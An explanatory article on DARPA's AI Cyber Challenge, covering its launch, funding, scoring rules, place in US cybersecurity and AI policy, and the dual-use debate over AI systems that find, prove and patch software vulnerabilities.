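# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge in US national cybersecurity and AI policy

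## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and what did the White House announce in August 2023?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition in which the US government offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, joined in March 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave competitors access to their AI models.

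The White House and DARPA launched the competition five months after the Biden administration published its National Cybersecurity Strategy and less than three weeks after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the president.

### Flaws in shared code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers often maintain it, and companies and governments build it into their own products.

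Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, shows what can go wrong with this arrangement. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker who got the library to record a specially written line of text, for instance by typing it into a login box, could make it fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The volunteers behind Log4j published a patch within days, but it was incomplete and they had to publish more. Every organisation that ran Log4j, often without knowing it, had to find its copies and update them.

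Some of those organisations ran critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would harm the country. When it announced AIxCC, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those in electrical grids and factories, contain open-source code. DARPA's experts considered critical infrastructure especially exposed because defenders had no tools that could secure systems on that scale.

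### What competitors had to build

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities on its own. The organisers planted new flaws in copies of real open-source projects and gave the copies to the systems, after which the teams could not intervene. "There's no human in the loop," Andrew Carney, who managed the programme in its later stages, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

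To score well in the final, a system had to do more than point at suspicious code, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Taesoo Kim, who co-wrote the paper, led a finalist team, and the research group had access to the organisers' records. A system earned one or two points for proving that a flaw was real by producing an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working, because a finished repair saves a developer more time than a bug report does. Later submissions earned fewer points, down to half for a last-minute one, and a system that sent in many wrong answers lost part of its score.

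DARPA's draft scoring rules, released for comment in December 2023, already penalised systems for "spamming guesses" and rewarded only patches that real maintainers would probably accept.

AIxCC's predecessor was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. More than 100 teams entered, and it ended in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 with what DARPA calls the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, got the top score. The machines worked on compiled programs, without the source code, inside DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. Zhang and colleagues note that the contest emphasized exploiting flaws. AIxCC used the source code of real-world software, written in C and Java, and asked for repairs. It also gave teams large language models, the technology behind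 chatbots, which did not exist in usable form in 2016.

### The announcement of 9 August 2023

DARPA publicly launched the challenge at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. During his opening speech, Jeff Moss handed the stage to Perri Adams, the DARPA programme manager in charge, for what Infosecurity Magazine called a surprise announcement. The White House published its own statement the same day. Reporters had already heard the plan on 8 August from Adams and two White House officials: Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity.

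The plan had three stages. A qualifying event in spring 2024 would select up to 20 teams for a semifinal that August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Up to five of those teams would win money and advance to a final at DEF CON 2025. Each team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident.

Officials expressed varying confidence about how the winning systems would be used. The White House statement was the most confident, saying that winning code would be "put to use right away" to protect the country's most vital software. According to FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge to identify and fix open-source software*, Neuberger told reporters that the government looked forward to applying the results across federal agencies, and mentioned energy grids and transport signalling. An unnamed senior official was more cautious in Axios' *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI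 cybersecurity tools* (2023), saying that agencies might use the tools on some of their own systems, depending on what the teams produced.

In August 2023, Adams said only that DARPA would ask prize winners to make their systems available to the public for free. A year later, DARPA (2024) required every finalist to agree to an open-source release before it could collect its prize money or compete in the final.

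### Where the idea came from

One short account of the competition's origin begins with the White House, and another begins with DARPA. Science adviser Prabhakar told reporters that the president's staff had "asked DARPA to take on" the use of AI in cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *The White House's 'AI Cyber Challenge' aims to crowdsource national security solutions*. DARPA's staff biography *Perri Adams* credits Adams with creating AIxCC. Adams has also talked publicly about having to pitch the competition within DARPA, according to the topics listed in the notes to Security Conversations' *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era* (2026).

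Both can be true, since the White House may have asked for work on a broad subject, and a programme manager may have turned the request into a contest or already had one in mind. Prabhakar's remark does not include a date for the request, so the order of events is unclear. Prabhakar knew the format well, having been DARPA's director when the Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016. That experience may be connected to the choice of a contest, but this is only a guess.

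DARPA's reasons for choosing a prize contest are better documented. Rob McHenry, the agency's deputy director, said at the launch that it had modelled AIxCC on its Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles and wanted to "again create this kind of new ecosystem" of competing teams. Carney later added, on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that when well-informed experts doubt that something will work, DARPA takes it as a sign that the question is worth a challenge. Some of the eventual finalists shared those doubts while they competed.

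### What the partners contributed

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project for companies and individuals working on open-source security, became "challenge advisor". According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023), it would guide the teams towards problems that matter in practice. By December 2023 it had the more specific job of helping DARPA design test projects that resembled publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The White House also counted on OpenSSF for the much larger task of getting the winning code into use.

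The launch statements described the four AI companies' contributions only as "expertise" and "cutting-edge technology". ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, published after the final, lists $350,000 in language-model credits each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with technical support. These credits total $1.05 million, a little under 4% of the prize money. Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, at the semifinal stage, and supplied subject experts throughout the competition.

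The figures for individual teams are harder to reconcile. ARPA-H says each of the three companies gave $50,000 to each of the seven finalists, or $150,000 per team. Zhang and colleagues report that each team had $50,000 in model credits for the final, so the other $100,000 presumably went toward development during the preceding year. They also report $85,000 per team in Azure computing, but it is unclear who paid for it, since ARPA-H credits Microsoft with Azure donations only for the semifinal.

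Infosecurity Magazine reported that DARPA, not the companies, would provide all of the prize money. The official descriptions do not mention model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or unreleased models. Teams appear to have used the models much as any business customer would, except that they did not pay.

### The prize money

Officials and reporters gave several totals for AIxCC, from "almost $20 million" to $29.5 million. The totals differ because DARPA made two changes on 13 December 2023.

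| | Plan of August 2023 | Plan from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal | 5 teams × $2 million = $10 million | 7 teams × $2 million = $14 million |
| Final | $4 million + $3 million + $1.5 million = $8.5 million | the same, $8.5 million |
| Small businesses | 7 × $1 million = $7 million, as research funding | 7 × $1 million = $7 million, as prizes |
| Total | $25.5 million | $29.5 million |

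The "almost $20 million" in the White House statement was the $18.5 million in prizes for the semifinal and final. It did not include $7 million in research funding for small businesses. In December 2023 DARPA raised the number of finalists from five to seven, which added $4 million in prizes (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023). It also cancelled the solicitation for small-business research funding and offered the same $7 million as prizes for small businesses. DARPA's *AIxCC* gives the new prize total as $29.5 million. The advertised prizes therefore grew by $11 million, but only $4 million of that was new money.

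The December changes also simplified the schedule by merging the qualifying event with the semifinal. This gave teams from March to July 2024 to build their systems, with no early round to cut the field to 20. DARPA tested nearly 40 systems at the semifinal.

In March 2024, DARPA awarded small-business prizes of $1 million each to seven companies (DARPA, 2024). Four of the winners later reached the final: Trail of Bits, Lacrosse, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug. The small-business category was broad enough to include the last two, which had entered through companies but which Zhang and colleagues class as academic teams.

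### Why a health agency joined

ARPA-H joined the AI Cyber Challenge as a partner on 21 March 2024, a month after a ransomware attack crippled Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays. DARPA (2024) cited the federal investigation of that attack when it announced the partnership. "Off-the-shelf software tools aren't cutting it," said Renee Wegrzyn, then ARPA-H's director. DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, added that hospitals depend on transport, water and energy, so an attack on any of these can affect patients.

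ARPA-H contributed knowledge of medical systems and $20 million, which was meant to reward top performers and to help move the finished technology into medical devices, hospital computer systems and biotech equipment. How much went to each purpose is uncertain. DARPA described the prize pool as larger, but in August 2024, five months after ARPA-H joined, it still gave the total as $29.5 million. Either ARPA-H took over part of the existing prizes or most of its money was meant for the work after the contest. A later sum was clearly for that work. In the DARPA podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, explained that the two agencies had added $1.4 million at the final for putting the systems to use in real infrastructure software, and that teams could earn this money $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 each.

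Health care was a minor part of the public case for the challenge at its launch. Adams mentioned "life saving medical devices" as one example of software to defend, according to Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023). Health care became more prominent after March 2024. DARPA now places it "at the center" of critical infrastructure on its programme page, and ARPA-H argued in 2025 that ransomware attacks on the sector had risen by 300% in a decade and had closed some hospitals permanently. Jennifer Roberts, an office director at ARPA-H, said that a third of US hospitals were at risk of bankruptcy and that a single attack could therefore determine whether one stayed open.

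The health agency had a visible but modest influence on the contest itself. Three of the 24 software projects in the final were specifically medical: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and a tool for converting health records. Zhang and colleagues count 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers planted in the final, none of them in those three projects, so the systems could score there only by finding previously unknown flaws. Hospitals also run general-purpose libraries of the kind that held the planted flaws, such as those for reading PDF files, so the benefit to health care did not depend on the medical projects alone.

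### From launch to final

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2023 | The White House and DARPA announce AIxCC at Black Hat |
| 13 December 2023 | DARPA raises the number of finalists to seven and merges the first two rounds |
| 11 March 2024 | Seven small businesses receive $1 million each |
| 21 March 2024 | ARPA-H joins with $20 million |
| August 2024 | Semifinal at DEF CON; seven of 42 entrants advance, with $2 million each |
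| Before the final | Finalists test their systems in three unscored practice rounds |
| August 2025 | DARPA and ARPA-H announce the winners at DEF CON, after a final in which the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours |

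## How did it fit the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy and federal work on open-source software?

AIxCC matched several aims of the National Cybersecurity Strategy, but there is little sign that anyone planned it as part of the strategy. Neither version of the implementation plan includes it as an initiative, and the federal working group on open-source software left it out of its report covering 2023. The group did list it in August 2024, a year after the challenge launched.

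### What the strategy asked for

In March 2023 the Biden administration said that more capable organisations should carry more of the responsibility for cyber defence, and that everyone should have stronger reasons to invest in long-term security.

Objective 3.3 of the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed that Congress make software companies liable when they failed to take reasonable precautions. At the time, companies could sell insecure products and disclaim all liability for the harm in their contracts. Under the proposal, companies that followed good practice would get a "safe harbor" from liability. Open-source developers would not be responsible for what happened after a company built their component into a commercial product. Such a law might have made a company that shipped Log4j liable for harm from Log4Shell, but not the volunteers who wrote the library.

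AIxCC fits this only partly. It used public money and AI companies' models to help secure code that volunteers maintain, which moved some of the work to organisations better able to pay for it. But it placed no obligations on software companies. It more closely matches the White House's promise, at the end of the objective, to keep investing in secure software, including memory-safe languages, development techniques and testing tools. A system that finds and patches flaws is arguably a testing tool.

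The challenge may also be relevant to software liability. The White House wanted the safe harbour from liability to change as new tools for discovering vulnerabilities appeared. If AI repair became cheap and reliable, a company might have to use it to keep its legal protection. This is an inference, since objective 3.3 does not mention automated repair.

A DARPA competition would seem to fit most naturally under Objective 4.2, on federal research. In it, the White House promised research to prevent and reduce risks in existing and future technologies. It listed AI among the technologies that need securing, along with cloud computing, telecommunications and encryption, but did not mention using AI to secure other software, which was the purpose of AIxCC.

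When the competition launched, ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting* said it "appears to build on" the strategy's aim of closer ties with industry and the open-source community. But the White House statement it quoted described AIxCC as a step towards "the responsible advancement of emerging technologies", which sounds more like AI policy than the cybersecurity strategy.

### The implementation plans

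The White House announced a plan for carrying out the strategy in a *Fact Sheet* (2023) on 13 July 2023, just under four weeks before it announced AIxCC. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) contains 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a deadline. Two come close to AIxCC's subject:

- **Initiative 4.1.2** concerns open-source software. It gave the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, the job of setting up an Open-Source Software Security Initiative (OS3I). The contributing agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, the National Science Foundation and the White House budget office.
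- **Initiative 4.2.1** is the only one under the research objective. It asked the Office of Science and Technology Policy to steer research money towards memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a common class of flaw.

Neither initiative mentions AIxCC or lists DARPA as a contributor, and no other initiative in the plan names the competition in its title. Arati Prabhakar's office was leading the plan's work on memory-safe languages the same summer that she presented AIxCC to reporters, separately from the plan.

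The omission has innocent explanations. The White House wrote that the plan did not cover all federal agencies' cybersecurity work. Listing the competition publicly in July would also have spoiled the surprise announcement DARPA planned for August.

Those explanations are weaker for the May 2024 update, because AIxCC had been public for nine months by then. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) lists 100 initiatives, 31 of them new, and was reserved for high-impact work that needed senior attention and coordination between agencies. AIxCC seems to qualify, since presidential advisers had announced it and ARPA-H had joined DARPA in March, yet no initiative title mentions it. A new initiative on open-source software, 4.1.8, adds the Department of Defense, DARPA's parent, as a contributor. It covers meeting with the open-source community, making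 progress towards memory-safe languages and promoting investment.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published an assessment of the country's defences, the *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States*, alongside the update. Its closest reference to AIxCC is to "an advanced cybersecurity program" to build AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities in critical software. The passage does not name the competition, and it attributes the programme to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, two months after AIxCC began. ONCD may have meant AIxCC and linked it to the later order, or it may have meant something else.

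The same report shows that an initiative could be counted as completed without achieving much. ONCD counted 33 of the 36 initiatives due by early 2024 as finished on time, including 4.1.2 and 4.2.1. In its progress table, however, 4.2.1 has become the publication of an updated research strategy, which does little by itself to make memory-safe languages more mature or more widely used. Even if AIxCC had been on the list, being marked completed would have been little evidence of its success.

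### The working group on open-source software

*Securing the Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024), the White House report on OS3I's first full year under the strategy, begins its account of the group with Log4Shell and dates its founding to 2022. Elsewhere, the report describes OS3I as a group that ONCD established under initiative 4.1.2, which dates from July 2023. Most likely, the group already existed and the plan gave it a larger role and official status.

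The administration had already put existing work under the strategy once before AIxCC, and that work fit only loosely where it was placed. In support of initiative 4.1.2, the plan cites a passage from objective 4.1 about fixing the internet's technical foundations, while the January 2024 report cites the sentence about secure software from objective 3.3.

DARPA was one of 14 members of OS3I, which also included CISA and the National Security Agency. The group consisted of staff who coordinated policy, and it had no obvious power to start a competition, but DARPA and ONCD could have discussed one there.

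ONCD, CISA, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Management and Budget were certainly working together by August 2023. In the same week as the AIxCC launch, they published a request for information asking the public what the government should prioritise in open-source security over the long term. The comment period closed on 8 November, after 107 responses. The timing suggests that the agencies coordinated publicity to some extent, or at least that the people behind each project knew about the other's plans, but it does not show that one project grew out of the other.

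The White House's January 2024 report on what OS3I achieved in 2023 does not mention AIxCC. DARPA appears only as a member and as a co-author of the request for information. The section on investment in open source describes a National Science Foundation call for proposals but no prize competition. The report gives credit for that call and for CISA's roadmap, both the work of single members, so DARPA's ownership of the competition would not explain the omission. The staff are also unlikely to have overlooked AIxCC, because OS3I had reviewed the government's existing research on open-source security that year.

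The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (August 2024) sets out twelve areas of government action. AIxCC is item 1(c), after a planned National Science Foundation grant track and a project to measure how much critical infrastructure relies on open-source code. It is the first of seven DARPA efforts listed across the twelve areas. The White House presented all of the listed work as "in alignment with" the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy and as support for the public's recommendations.

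The second part of that statement cannot be literally true of AIxCC's origin, because DARPA announced the competition three months before the comment period closed. Respondents did ask for research into AI for secure software development, so the comments gave AIxCC some support after it was announced. The phrase "in alignment with" could describe any programme with compatible aims.

The documents suggest that DARPA and the president's science and security advisers developed AIxCC separately, and that the cybersecurity office later included it in its account. They are fairly strong evidence about the official paperwork, but weaker evidence about people's reasons. If the White House's undated request to DARPA came after March 2023, the people who made it may well have had the strategy in mind.

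### Repairing code or preventing flaws

AIxCC focused on finding and patching existing flaws in software, whereas most of the strategy's software initiatives aimed to prevent them. Patching a flaw does not change the conditions that produced it.

Memory safety is the clearest case. A program in C can write past the end of the memory it has set aside, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. A patch fixes only one such error, while a memory-safe language such as Rust blocks most of them, either by refusing to compile the code or by stopping the program when the error occurs. In the January 2024 report, the White House cited analyses by Microsoft and the Chromium browser project which suggest that memory errors cause 70% or more of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in leading applications.

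There are four broad options, and the government was pursuing all of them.

| Approach | What it can remove | What it leaves | Who has to act | Federal work in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix flaws | Individual flaws in existing code | Flaws that the tools miss, and new ones | Maintainers, who must check and accept patches | AIxCC |
| Move to memory-safe languages | Most memory errors | Errors in a program's logic | Developers, who must learn the language and maintain the new code | TRACTOR; initiative 4.2.1 |
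| Use formal methods | Violations of any property that developers specify and prove | Problems outside the specification | Developers with the right tools and training | DARPA's PROVERS and V-SPELLS |
| Make vendors liable | Companies' freedom to ignore security at no cost | Existing flaws, until companies respond | Congress, then companies | A legal symposium and workshops |

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, contrasts with AIxCC. The August 2024 summary lists this new programme directly below AIxCC. It aims to use program analysis and machine learning to translate old C programs into Rust with a high degree of automation, producing code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write.

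AIxCC and TRACTOR require different work from software maintainers. An AIxCC patch may change a few lines in a language the maintainer knows, and the maintainer can read, test and reject it. TRACTOR would change the whole program, and the translation must keep every behaviour that other software depends on, but it would remove thousands of possible memory errors that nobody has found yet. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, told the government that a rewrite also needs an active community with the skills to maintain it. Without that community, nobody would understand the new code, even if a few people understood the old code.

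Respondents broadly agreed that memory-safe languages were worth adopting and that adopting them would be much easier in new projects. Many wanted the government to translate the most critical old libraries first. Others objected that translation would use a lot of resources and probably introduce errors. Several doubted that companies would do it without an incentive. Most preferred voluntary adoption, though several wanted mandates.

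The incidents the White House used to explain its open-source work strengthen the case for repair. One was Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j. Moving to memory-safe languages would not have prevented it, because Log4j was already written in Java, which is memory-safe. Memory safety also would not have prevented the other incident, a backdoor that someone deliberately hid in the compression tool XZ Utils and that was discovered in 2024. AIxCC did include Java programs, but a contest about accidental flaws is not obviously good preparation for a deliberate backdoor.

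Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property, can address more than memory errors. DARPA's PROVERS programme was trying to build them into ordinary development tools. V-SPELLS aimed more narrowly to replace hand-written code that reads untrusted input with machine-generated code that DARPA described as proven free of vulnerabilities. Both approaches take longer to apply to a large existing program than a patch does, because someone first has to specify what the code should do.

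Liability was the most ambitious option and made the least progress. ONCD held the legal symposium called for in the first plan. The second plan kept the initiative's title and added a series of workshops, with a deadline of March 2025, about ten weeks after the end of Biden's term. In May 2024, ONCD still described this work as groundwork for "possible legislation".

Repair and prevention are compatible in principle, since translating a large program into a memory-safe language takes years and someone has to fix its flaws in the meantime. AI could help with both, and in its 2024 report ONCD suggested that AI tools might eventually do the translation. But repair was easier for the government to start. DARPA could launch a competition with its own money and willing partners, while liability needed an act of Congress and memory safety needed the cooperation of many developers. This may partly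 explain why repair got the prominent launch, although the strategy put more emphasis on prevention.

### Warnings about AI, and money for repairs

Respondents to the request for information saw promise in AI that fixes vulnerabilities quickly, but warned that without proven best practices it might produce "insecure or imprecise results". They wanted the government to establish best practices and ways to validate the output before anyone relied on AI to write secure code, create tests, choose reviewers or repair vulnerabilities. For translation into memory-safe languages, they expected people would have to check the AI's work closely at first and less over time.

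This directly challenged the premise of AIxCC, in which the systems worked without human help. The competition partly answered the challenge by testing patches and deducting points from systems that submitted many wrong ones. A contest can show how often AI repairs work under known conditions, but it does not give a hospital or a volunteer maintainer a procedure for deciding whether to trust a particular patch. The White House's twelve areas of action include research on formal methods and better measures of software security, but no framework for validating AI-written fixes.

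The other demand concerned funding. The Apache Software Foundation argued that funding for open-source security must pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Finding more vulnerabilities without funding fixes can make things worse for volunteers, who get more reports but no more time to handle them. Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, told the government that more than half of maintainers call themselves "unpaid hobbyists". Several respondents recommended something like Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which puts public money into open-source software, and some asked for direct payments to independent developers.

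AIxCC partly met the demand by rewarding patches more highly than discoveries, so the systems it paid for were at least supposed to deliver repairs. But the prizes went to the teams that built the systems, and a maintainer who received a patch would still have to review, test and release it, usually without pay. Among the twelve areas, the National Science Foundation's planned grant track for safe and secure open-source projects came closest to direct support. The rest of the list offered tools, training, guidance and channels for sharing information, but no fund to pay maintainers for repairs.

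## How did it fit Biden's AI policy, and why did officials call it defensive?

The White House left AIxCC out of its cybersecurity plans but counted it as part of its AI policy from the first day. In its launch statement of 9 August 2023, it listed the competition alongside a public test of AI models, AI companies' voluntary commitments and an executive order still in preparation.

### From the DEF CON test to the voluntary commitments

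In early May 2023, a senior official told reporters that major AI companies had agreed to open their models to public testing at DEF CON that August, according to a White House transcript. Thousands of people would check the models against two sets of federal principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. They would use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. The official said that red-teaming had worked well in cybersecurity and that the government was adapting it for language models.

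The test at DEF CON began in the same week as the AIxCC launch. Participants looked for faults in AI models, while AIxCC would use AI models to look for faults in other software. The official had said in May that the country must manage AI's risks before it could get the benefits. The test addressed those risks, and AIxCC gave the administration a benefit it could cite.

The voluntary commitments came between the two, on 21 July. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include all four AIxCC partners.

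The last of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers the use of AI against cyber threats. The companies agreed to support research on advanced AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", and "combating cyber threats" is the third example, after climate change and cancer. Nineteen days later, Perri Adams of DARPA described cybersecurity as "one of society's greatest challenges" when announcing AIxCC. The similar wording may be deliberate, but neither launch statement presents the competition as a way to carry out the commitment. DARPA had probably approached its partners before the commitments were published, since 19 days is a short time to sign up four large companies.

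Commitment 8 sets no minimum contribution or deadline, so a company could meet it with almost any relevant project. Giving competitors free access to models was at least a concrete contribution.

Commitment 1 addresses the same ability as a danger. The companies promised to test how their models could help people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, while "bearing in mind" that this ability could also be useful for defence and might belong in a product. The White House and the companies had therefore acknowledged the dual-use problem in writing before AIxCC began. However, the promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so they did not cover the models that companies could offer AIxCC teams at the launch.

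### The pilots under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, since revoked, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 covers AI in critical infrastructure and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). It does not name AIxCC, but it gave two departments a closely related task.

The Defense Department had 180 days to complete a pilot project for national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security had the same deadline for a pilot covering other government systems. Each had to develop, test and deploy AI, "such as large-language models", to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software and networks. After 270 days, each had to report to the president's national security adviser on the flaws it had found and fixed and the lessons it had learned. These pilots may be the "advanced cybersecurity program" that ONCD attributed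 to the order in its 2024 report.

The order also treats this ability as a threat. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes models that could enable powerful cyberattacks "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". According to GovCIO Media's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, Biden warned at the signing that AI "in the wrong hands" could make it easier for hackers to exploit software flaws.

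CISA ran the Homeland Security pilot from late 2023 to early 2024, and its report went to the White House on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes a narrower project than the order suggests. The agency asked whether security products that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than products that do not. It tested products available by the end of 2023 in a controlled environment and during security assessments of federal partners' networks.

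CISA concluded from the pilot that AI was best used to supplement existing tools, not replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new product for a gain that "may be negligible", and some tools were unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. The public summary does not include the number of flaws found or fixed in the pilot.

Two weeks after CISA's report, the AIxCC semifinal produced more encouraging results. The competing systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, according to DARPA (2025). They also found a real bug in SQLite3, a database engine that billions of devices use. These results are consistent with CISA's findings, because purpose-built systems looking for planted flaws had an easier task than commercial products on working government networks. But they suggest that CISA's verdict applied more to what agencies could buy in 2023 than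 to what the technology could do.

### The officials' argument

"Cybersecurity is a race between offense and defense," deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said in Reuters' *White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks* (2023). She said malicious actors were already using AI to find vulnerabilities faster and to build malicious software. Reuters compared this with a warning from Canada's cybersecurity chief, Samy Khoury, whose agency had seen AI used for phishing emails, malicious code and disinformation. Khoury's examples support Neuberger's claim about malicious software but not her claim about finding vulnerabilities, which mattered more for AIxCC. She may have had secret intelligence, but there was little public evidence for that claim in August 2023.

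Officials next argued that people could not keep up with the amount of code. DARPA said software was creating "an expanding attack surface", and Adams argued that defending critical software automatically would have the greatest effect. This part of the case was strong from the start, because few open-source projects can pay anyone to review code on the scale of Wireshark, a program in the AIxCC final with 4.9 million lines.

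"We see the promise of AI in enabling defense to be one step ahead," Neuberger told reporters, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while warning that there was "no magic one shot" that would secure the country. The competition was also meant to attract more people to cyber defense. Neuberger wanted a larger community of defenders who would use the companies' models to "race faster". In SecurityWeek's *White House Offers Prize Money for Hacker-Thwarting AI*, science adviser Arati Prabhakar called the contest "a clarion call for all kinds of creative people".

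Adams was more careful, saying AI had significant potential for cybersecurity "when used responsibly". Adams also said that AIxCC, if it succeeded, would show how AI could benefit society. Such an example would be useful to an administration asking companies to accept limits on AI.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone, because if attackers and defenders both get faster, the gap between them may stay the same. "One step ahead" could also mean either finding a flaw before attackers do or having the repair installed before they exploit the flaw. AIxCC addressed the first and part of the second, since its systems also wrote patches. It could not make anyone install them, which each affected organisation had to do for itself in the case of Log4Shell.

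### How the scoring rewarded repair

Officials called AIxCC defensive partly because of its purpose, but the rules mattered too. In the final, a system could submit four kinds of work, as Zhang and colleagues describe:

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
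| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a warning from another tool is about a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A correct link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Teams earned three times as many points for a patch as for a proof. They could lose as many points for an incorrect bundle as they would earn for a correct one, because a developer who relies on an incorrect bundle may spend hours looking in the wrong place.

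Accuracy affected the whole score for each software project. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right half the time lost 6% and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit the formula (1 − a)⁴ for the share of points lost, where a is the share of correct submissions. The penalty stayed small until a system was wrong about half the time and then rose quickly, which left teams room to experiment. It was lenient by the standards of a volunteer maintainer, who would probably stop reading a system's patches if half of them were bad.

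DARPA also changed a rule after the semifinal in a way that favoured repair. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for a patch, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching flaws but weak at finding them. In the final, systems could submit patches without their own proof, and three of the seven teams built systems that sometimes did so. The organisers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs.

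AIxCC teams did not attack each other, unlike the machines in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. In that kind of contest, a team gains by using a flaw against its rivals, so it has a reason to keep the flaw secret. In AIxCC, when one team proved a flaw, its proof became a test that the other teams' patches had to pass. An input that crashed the program was enough to prove a flaw, so a system did not have to produce a working attack that took control of anything.

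### The dual-use objection

A system that finds, proves and patches flaws is useful to attackers even if its designers care mainly about the patch, because an attacker can use it to find and prove flaws without fixing them. Scoring rules influence what teams build during a contest, but not how other people use the result.

DARPA's plans for the finished systems strengthen the objection. The agency required an open-source release and wanted the designs to be able to analyse "any open source or private code base". Anyone, including criminals and foreign intelligence services, can download such a system and use it to analyse code that its owners have not checked.

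Supporters of open release reply that maintainers can scan new code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it and no user has installed it. They also argue that much of the system is used only for repair, and that even the proof has a defensive use, because every finalist's system reran it on the patched program to check the repair. They add that DARPA required real flaws found during the contest to be disclosed privately under Linux Foundation practices.

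The most important of these points is that defenders can act first, but this only helps if somebody runs the tool, checks the patch, releases it and gets users to install it. Attackers need just one flaw that nobody has fixed. A published patch can also draw attackers' attention to the flaw it fixes, so users who update late may be in more danger than before.

Keeping the systems secret would have made little difference by September 2026, because attackers could get similar tools elsewhere. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. The case for secrecy was stronger when the AIxCC final ended in August 2025, but even then the systems depended on commercial models that anyone could rent.

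### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a much larger effort than any AIxCC system had made. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated process using the company's cybersecurity model found, confirmed and generated patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for $1.2 million. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. OpenAI also reported that the kernel's maintainers were moving quickly to fix them.

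The process included a stage that assessed how attackers could exploit each flaw. According to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI's agents built working exploits for all 948, at about $1,280 per flaw. Defenders have a legitimate use for this information because it shows which repairs are urgent and leaves little doubt that a flaw is real. But a single run produced complete sets of both repairs and attacks, and the AIxCC rules never asked for the attacks.

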